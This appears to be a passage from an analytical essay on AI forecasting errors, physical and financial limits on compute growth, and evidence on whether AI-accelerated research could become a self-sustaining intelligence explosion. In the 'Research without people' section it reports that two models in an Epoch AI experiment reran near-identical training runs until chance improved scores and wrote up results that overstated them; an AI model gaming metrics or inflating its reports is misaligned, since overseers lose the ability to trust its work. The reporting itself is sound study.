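Todd's two forecasts of test scores were higher than most, but still much too low. He did better on METR's measure, where he predicted six hours. In January 2026 Cotra, who works at METR, forecast a 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. By March she already considered her forecasts for software much too conservative.

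The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve an open problem of the kind on the Millennium Prize list, seven famous problems that each carry a million-dollar prize, in about 2054. Todd wrote that AI seemed to have solved one in September 2026, though formally validating the result could take several years. He had given that a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people to predict it, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

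Todd attributes his errors to two assumptions. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also treated a rise from 2% to 4% on a test as equal to a rise from 10% to 12%, but at low scores it is closer to a rise from 10% to 20%, since both are doublings. The second mistake leads people to underestimate growth even when it follows a sigmoid, because the early part of a sigmoid is almost exponential.

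Company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they said would happen in six months took between six and 18. *AI 2027* was also too fast, but he ranks it among the most accurate forecasts because events had moved 70% to 90% as quickly as it described. Its revenue forecast was too low. It gave the largest AI company $38 billion in annualised revenue in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Naam's ratio of 111 for the same scenario is for the length of research tasks that agents complete reliably and without help, and a scenario can be far off on that while being nearly right about revenue and general pace.

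Todd's review has limits as evidence. He had argued in 2025 that human-level AI might arrive by 2030, and he chose which forecasts to include. Several of his measures also tend to rise together, since a model that improves at mathematics usually improves at programming, so they aren't independent evidence. Of his own formal forecasts, three fell within his stated ranges and two were much too low. His revenue forecast of $225 billion by the end of 2026 may prove too high.

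Forecasters did better on the economy. Most, including Todd, expected that AI would not yet have a large effect on employment or total output, and Todd thinks it hasn't had one.

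## What could slow or speed up AI progress

Forecasters may be able to identify a limit from the inputs that drive AI capability before the capability curve starts to flatten. If an input grows by a factor g each year and can grow M-fold before it hits a limit, it reaches that limit in log(M)/log(g) years. For example, an input that grows 2.5-fold a year and can increase a hundredfold will reach its limit in about five years. Forecasters rarely know M well, but in this example a limit twice as high would delay the date by only about nine months.

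*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, estimates growth in "effective compute" by multiplying three yearly gains, each of which has its own limits. Computing power per dollar improves about 1.5-fold, spending on hardware grows 2.5-fold, and algorithmic efficiency improves at least threefold, so developers need at most a third as much computing to reach a given level of performance. The product is about 11-fold growth a year, which the report rounds down to ten.

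### Chips and construction times

Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023. The drop isn't clear evidence of a limit, because buyers rushed to get Nvidia's H100 chip in 2023, after ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out. There are hints of a further slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

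Training runs have grown faster than the supply of chips. The compute used to train leading language models has risen about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. If a company's stock of chips grows 2.5-fold a year and its largest training run grows fivefold, the share of chips used for that run doubles each year. A company that starts with a tenth of its chips on the run would need all of them in just over three years. In 2025 Epoch AI expected developers to keep up the fivefold pace for one or two more years by shifting chips from other work to training. That puts the nearest limit on training compute in 2026 or 2027.

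Epoch AI also argued that growth in each company's total computing power would slow, because larger projects take longer to build.

| What the company has to do | Investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent processors | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buy processors | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or a power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
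| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

Each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to lead times. The delays accumulate because investors want to see what one stage earns before they pay for the next. If successive tenfold expansions take one, two and three years, a thousandfold expansion takes six years instead of three. By Epoch AI's estimate, a company on the current trend would own a trillion dollars' worth of computing equipment around 2030, but longer lead times would delay this to about 2035. In this account, growth keeps slowing but doesn't approach a ceiling.

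The argument has weak points, and Epoch AI listed most of them itself. xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, when one to two years was typical. Investors might also learn to judge a model's value before its release, so they wouldn't have to wait. The largest sites show no slowdown so far. Epoch AI reported that the record for computing capacity at a single site doubled every seven months from August 2024 to June 2026, which is growth of about 3.3-fold a year. But a site that takes two years to build reflects a decision made two years earlier, so a slowdown would appear in construction plans well before it appeared in this record.

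### Electricity, money, data and people

By January 2026 the AI chips sold worldwide needed more than ten gigawatts, roughly twice what New York City consumes, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. If computing capacity grows 2.5-fold a year and chips deliver 40% more computing per watt each year, the new electricity supply required still grows 1.8-fold a year. Large American power plants have taken two to six years to build. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that electricity and chip manufacturing, the two tightest constraints, would allow a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations by 2030. xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4 in 2025. If the largest training runs grew fivefold a year from there, they would reach that limit in the first half of 2029.

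Money may run short sooner. Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle were on course to spend more on buildings and equipment in the third quarter of 2026 than their operations brought in, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Companies that do this must borrow, sell shares or use up savings, so growth then depends on the confidence of lenders and shareholders, much as Casado warned. The size of the world economy also limits spending, however confident investors are. OpenAI had computing equipment worth about $15 billion in 2025, growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, it would reach $40 trillion in ten years, about a third of the world's current annual output. Spending growth therefore has to slow by the mid-2030s, and AI revenue will largely determine how much earlier it does.

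When developers divide extra compute equally between larger models and more data, a fivefold increase in compute increases training text about 2.2-fold. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that people had produced about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text, and that developers would exhaust it between 2026 and 2032. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens in 2025. If that amount grows 2.2-fold a year, it will reach 300 trillion around the end of 2027. The supply of text is the earliest dated limit after the limit on the share of chips used for training, but it is the easiest to get around. Genewein and colleagues expect that developers may replace much of the missing text with data that models generate by acting in simulations and in the real world. This works best where a program can check the results.

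Research effort is harder to count, so analysts usually track what it produces. Genewein and colleagues cautiously estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, and more recent work they cite puts the yearly gain at about sixfold. Research doesn't draw on a fixed stock that can run out, but each improvement tends to take more work than the last. When this slows progress depends on how fast companies can add researchers, human or artificial.

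### What slower compute growth would do to a trend

The table below again uses a test score that rises by ten points for every tenfold increase in compute, but it counts effective compute instead of training compute alone. The first row uses recent growth rates, and the other rows change one or both rates.

| Training compute per year | Algorithmic efficiency per year | Effective compute per year | Points gained per year |
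|---|---|---|---|
| × 5 | × 3 | × 15 | 11.8 |
| × 2.5 | × 3 | × 7.5 | 8.8 |
| × 2.5 | × 6 | × 15 | 11.8 |
| × 2.5 | × 2 | × 5 | 7.0 |
| no growth | × 3 | × 3 | 4.8 |

Halving the growth factor of compute slows progress by about a quarter. Over four years, the score rises by 35 points instead of 47, leaving developers about one year behind the old trend. If each tenfold increase in effective compute multiplied a time horizon by a fixed amount, a doubling time of four months would lengthen to 5.4 months. On a chart, either trend would bend once and then continue as a shallower straight line rather than level off.

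Sixfold yearly gains in algorithms would cancel the slowdown. But better algorithms come partly from experiments, which also need chips, so slower compute growth could reduce algorithmic progress too, as in the fourth row. Genewein and colleagues point out that some capabilities might grow in proportion to effective compute itself rather than its logarithm. The slowdown in the second row would then leave them 16 times lower after four years than they would otherwise be.

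### When AI does the research

All these calculations assume that people supply the research effort. If AI supplied it, better AI would lead to more research, which would in turn improve AI. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) asked what would happen if AI systems did all the research on AI software while the stock of chips stayed fixed.

The answer depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Doubling efficiency lets the same chips do twice as much research per month. But the next doubling requires 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last one, because researchers find the easy improvements first. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r)/2 times as long as the one before. The table assumes that the first doubling takes 12 months.

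| Doubling of efficiency | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 24 months | 12 months | 8.5 months |
| Third | 48 months | 12 months | 6 months |
| Fourth | 96 months | 12 months | 4.2 months |
| Fifth | 192 months | 12 months | 3 months |

When r is 1, diminishing returns exactly cancel the feedback and growth is exponential. Below 1, growth slows but never stops, and at 0.5 efficiency rises in a straight line. Above 1, growth speeds up. At r = 2, the time between doublings shrinks so quickly that an unlimited number of them would fit into 41 months. This is impossible in practice, so something outside the model must limit growth.

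Eth and Davidson estimated r by comparing growth in software efficiency with growth in research effort, which they approximated by the number of researchers. If efficiency tripled while cumulative effort doubled, for example, r would be about 1.6. They concluded from several areas of computing that r is probably above 1, and that the first AI able to do all the research might lead to dramatically better AI within months.

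In their data, researchers also had more chips to experiment with each year, so crediting the whole gain to the researchers' effort makes r look too high. If labour and experiments contribute equally, doubling the labour on a fixed stock of chips increases research output by only 41%, and r would have to exceed 2 for growth to speed up. Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also reduce the computing each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. Nobody has measured how large this effect is. Ho and Whitfill, of Epoch AI, think the debate rests on weaker data and assumptions than most people realise, and that experiments would do the most to settle it.

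Training time is another obstacle, since each new model can take months to train. Eth and Davidson think more efficient training could shorten the runs. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows mathematically that growth can't approach infinity at a fixed date unless the time for each cycle of AI improvement rapidly approaches zero. If every new model takes at least a month, growth could still be faster than exponential, but it would remain finite at every date.

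Genewein and colleagues expect real limits to turn any such growth into an S-curve eventually, at a point nobody can yet identify. An intelligence explosion could therefore happen even if Casado is right that everything is a sigmoid. His other claim, that computer systems don't show runaway growth, does conflict with an intelligence explosion, and it is the one that evidence from AI companies can test.

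### A doubled pace at Anthropic

From August to October 2026, a METR team examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team saw internal test scores, training data and staff surveys, and interviewed roughly 15 employees. Using Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's combined index, the team found that the company's progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before. The 95% confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, according to *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (EconoTimes, 2026). Overall, METR judged that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as before.

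Faster growth in training compute did not explain the current acceleration in AI R&D at Anthropic. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it, though METR had no decisive evidence and Anthropic's staff disagreed among themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

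A company that started behind its rivals may also have sped up simply by catching up with them. When METR included other companies' models, the acceleration fell to 1.4. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump, at Anthropic's Claude Mythos, and otherwise an unchanged pace. He thinks this interpretation is wrong once unreleased models are included.

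Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculated how much faster researchers would have to work to double the pace of AI progress. If compute and algorithms had contributed equally to progress and compute growth stayed the same, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. If labour and experiments matter equally in finding better algorithms, and the supply of experiments hasn't sped up, researchers would have to work about nine times as fast. Cotra estimated a range of four to nine times, or perhaps ten by now, since faster progress uses up easy ideas sooner.

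Anthropic employees reported speed-ups as high as 12 times in informal polls, close to Cotra's figure. METR gave those answers little weight, and self-reports have differed from experimental results before. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) cites an earlier METR study in which AI made programmers only 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast, although people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. In April, Anthropic's staff had estimated their speed-up in coding at about four times. Enthusiasm could explain much of the gap between that estimate and the study's result, but it explains less well why the staff's estimate rose from 1.25 times seven months earlier.

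The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, brought its forecasts forward because of METR's report. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of that by November. They now expect that in 2027 a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones, assuming that nobody deliberately slows development. One of their simpler methods reaches the same year by extending the recent pace with no further acceleration, so the forecast doesn't depend entirely on AI speeding up its own development. It does depend heavily on METR's estimate, and would be later if the true figure were closer to 1.4.

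### Research without people

AI is much weaker at replacing researchers than at helping them. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment that tested whether models could invent a training method as good as one people had recently published. The human method teaches a model from its own earlier mistakes. Two models that had never seen it, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, each got 3,000 GPU-hours and a strong existing method to beat.

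On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it made training much slower. At equal running times, it achieved 15%, and that gain seemed to come from techniques Sol already knew. Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their write-ups made the results look better than they were. A company that used such agents would have to check everything they reported, which would reduce the time saved.

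Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably seen the human method in training and still failed to match it, so they had trouble with carrying out the research as well as with having the idea. The experiment covers one method and a handful of models, and Owen and Bye think the same models would have done far worse a year earlier. But it agrees with *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, which argues from two case studies that agents' progress is largely confined to tasks whose results are easy to verify. It is also consistent with METR's report, because AI can help people work much faster without being able to do their jobs, and METR noted that AI had yet to carry out major model-training work on its own.

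### Naam's case against an explosion

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) accepts that AI already helps to improve itself but doubts that this will lead to runaway improvement. He argues that real research is harder than benchmarks, that companies need exponentially more resources to keep up the same pace, and that better AI may be necessary just to stop progress from slowing as ideas get harder to find. He estimates that the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself.

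Naam took his model from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). In that model, acceleration depends on a product of elasticities, each of which is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. For example, if 1% better AI increases research effort by 0.5%, and 1% more cumulative research improves AI by 0.8%, the product is 0.4. In a simplified version of the model, hiring and other outside inputs alone would produce a steady rate of progress, and the feedback loop between AI and research multiplies that rate by 1/(1 − product), or about 1.7 in this example. If the product is 1 or more, no steady rate exists and progress keeps accelerating. If AI did all the research with a fixed supply of chips, the first elasticity would be 1 and the product would equal Eth and Davidson's r.

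Naam's estimate puts the product between 0.1 and 0.2, which means the loop would make progress at most 1.25 times as fast. He published it in September, six weeks before METR's report. A speed-up of 1.7 implies a product of about 0.41, and the loop would need to be only 2.4 times stronger to sustain itself. If we start from METR's lower figure of 1.4 and again attribute 80% of the change to AI, the product is about 0.24, not far from Naam's range, and the loop would need to be 4.2 times stronger. All these figures also assume a steady pace, so they overstate the loop's strength if a sudden improvement in tools has produced a surge that will fade as the easy ideas run out.

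Based on their own rough calculation, Cunningham and colleagues agree with Naam that the loop is not yet self-sustaining, but they add that it seems to be getting stronger. This is the weakest point in Naam's argument. Today's product is low partly because people still do much of the research, and it would rise as AI took over more of their work, even if r stayed the same. Naam answers that even full automation wouldn't be enough. Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, agrees that self-improvement is real but also expects friction and growing complexity to prevent a rapid takeoff. Naam still expects very fast progress by the standards of almost any other technology, and admits that he could be underestimating AI, as many forecasters have.

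On this evidence, Casado was right that no computer system has entered a self-sustaining cycle of improvement, but the feedback such a cycle needs now appears to be present and growing.

### Signs of a ceiling or a runaway

Several measures together can separate the possible futures better than a capability curve can.

| Measure | Approaching ceiling | Continued exponential growth | Acceleration through feedback |
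|---|---|---|---|
| Orders for chips, power and data centres | Companies postpone or cancel projects | Orders grow by a steady factor | Orders need not change |
| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Shrinks despite more research | Stays about the same | Grows each year |
| Failure rates on hard tests | Stop falling at several companies | Fall by the same proportion each year | Fall by a larger proportion each year |
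| Research that AI completes without help | Levels off | Rises gradually | Extends to whole projects |

No single row of the table is enough to explain a change in the pace of progress. Cancelled data centres would lower the slope, as in the earlier example, but they would indicate a ceiling only if algorithmic gains shrank as well. A faster pace also has several possible causes. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* considers whether an earlier jump at Anthropic came from catching up with rivals, an unusually large increase in training compute, new skills that help with long tasks, or feedback. The first two would produce a temporary rise. A rise caused by feedback should continue after the company has caught up and while its compute grows at the normal rate. In April, Epoch AI attributed the acceleration it had found to reasoning models, a new technology that doesn't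 require feedback.

The work that AI can't yet do limits how much AI can speed up research. By Amdahl's law, if AI made nine tenths of research instantaneous and left the rest as slow as before, research could go only ten times faster. Epoch AI has divided AI research into more than sixty tasks and rated each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. Rating the tasks again later would show whether the lowest ratings are rising or whether a few tasks still hold up the rest, which the average alone wouldn't reveal.

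According to Cotra, Anthropic considers progress dramatically accelerated when it reaches twice the fastest pace sustained before AI contributed much, and when AI doing AI research is a plausible cause. Anthropic told investors that it might be about to reach this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. Outsiders cannot settle the question from released models, because the speed-up shows most clearly in models that Anthropic has not released.
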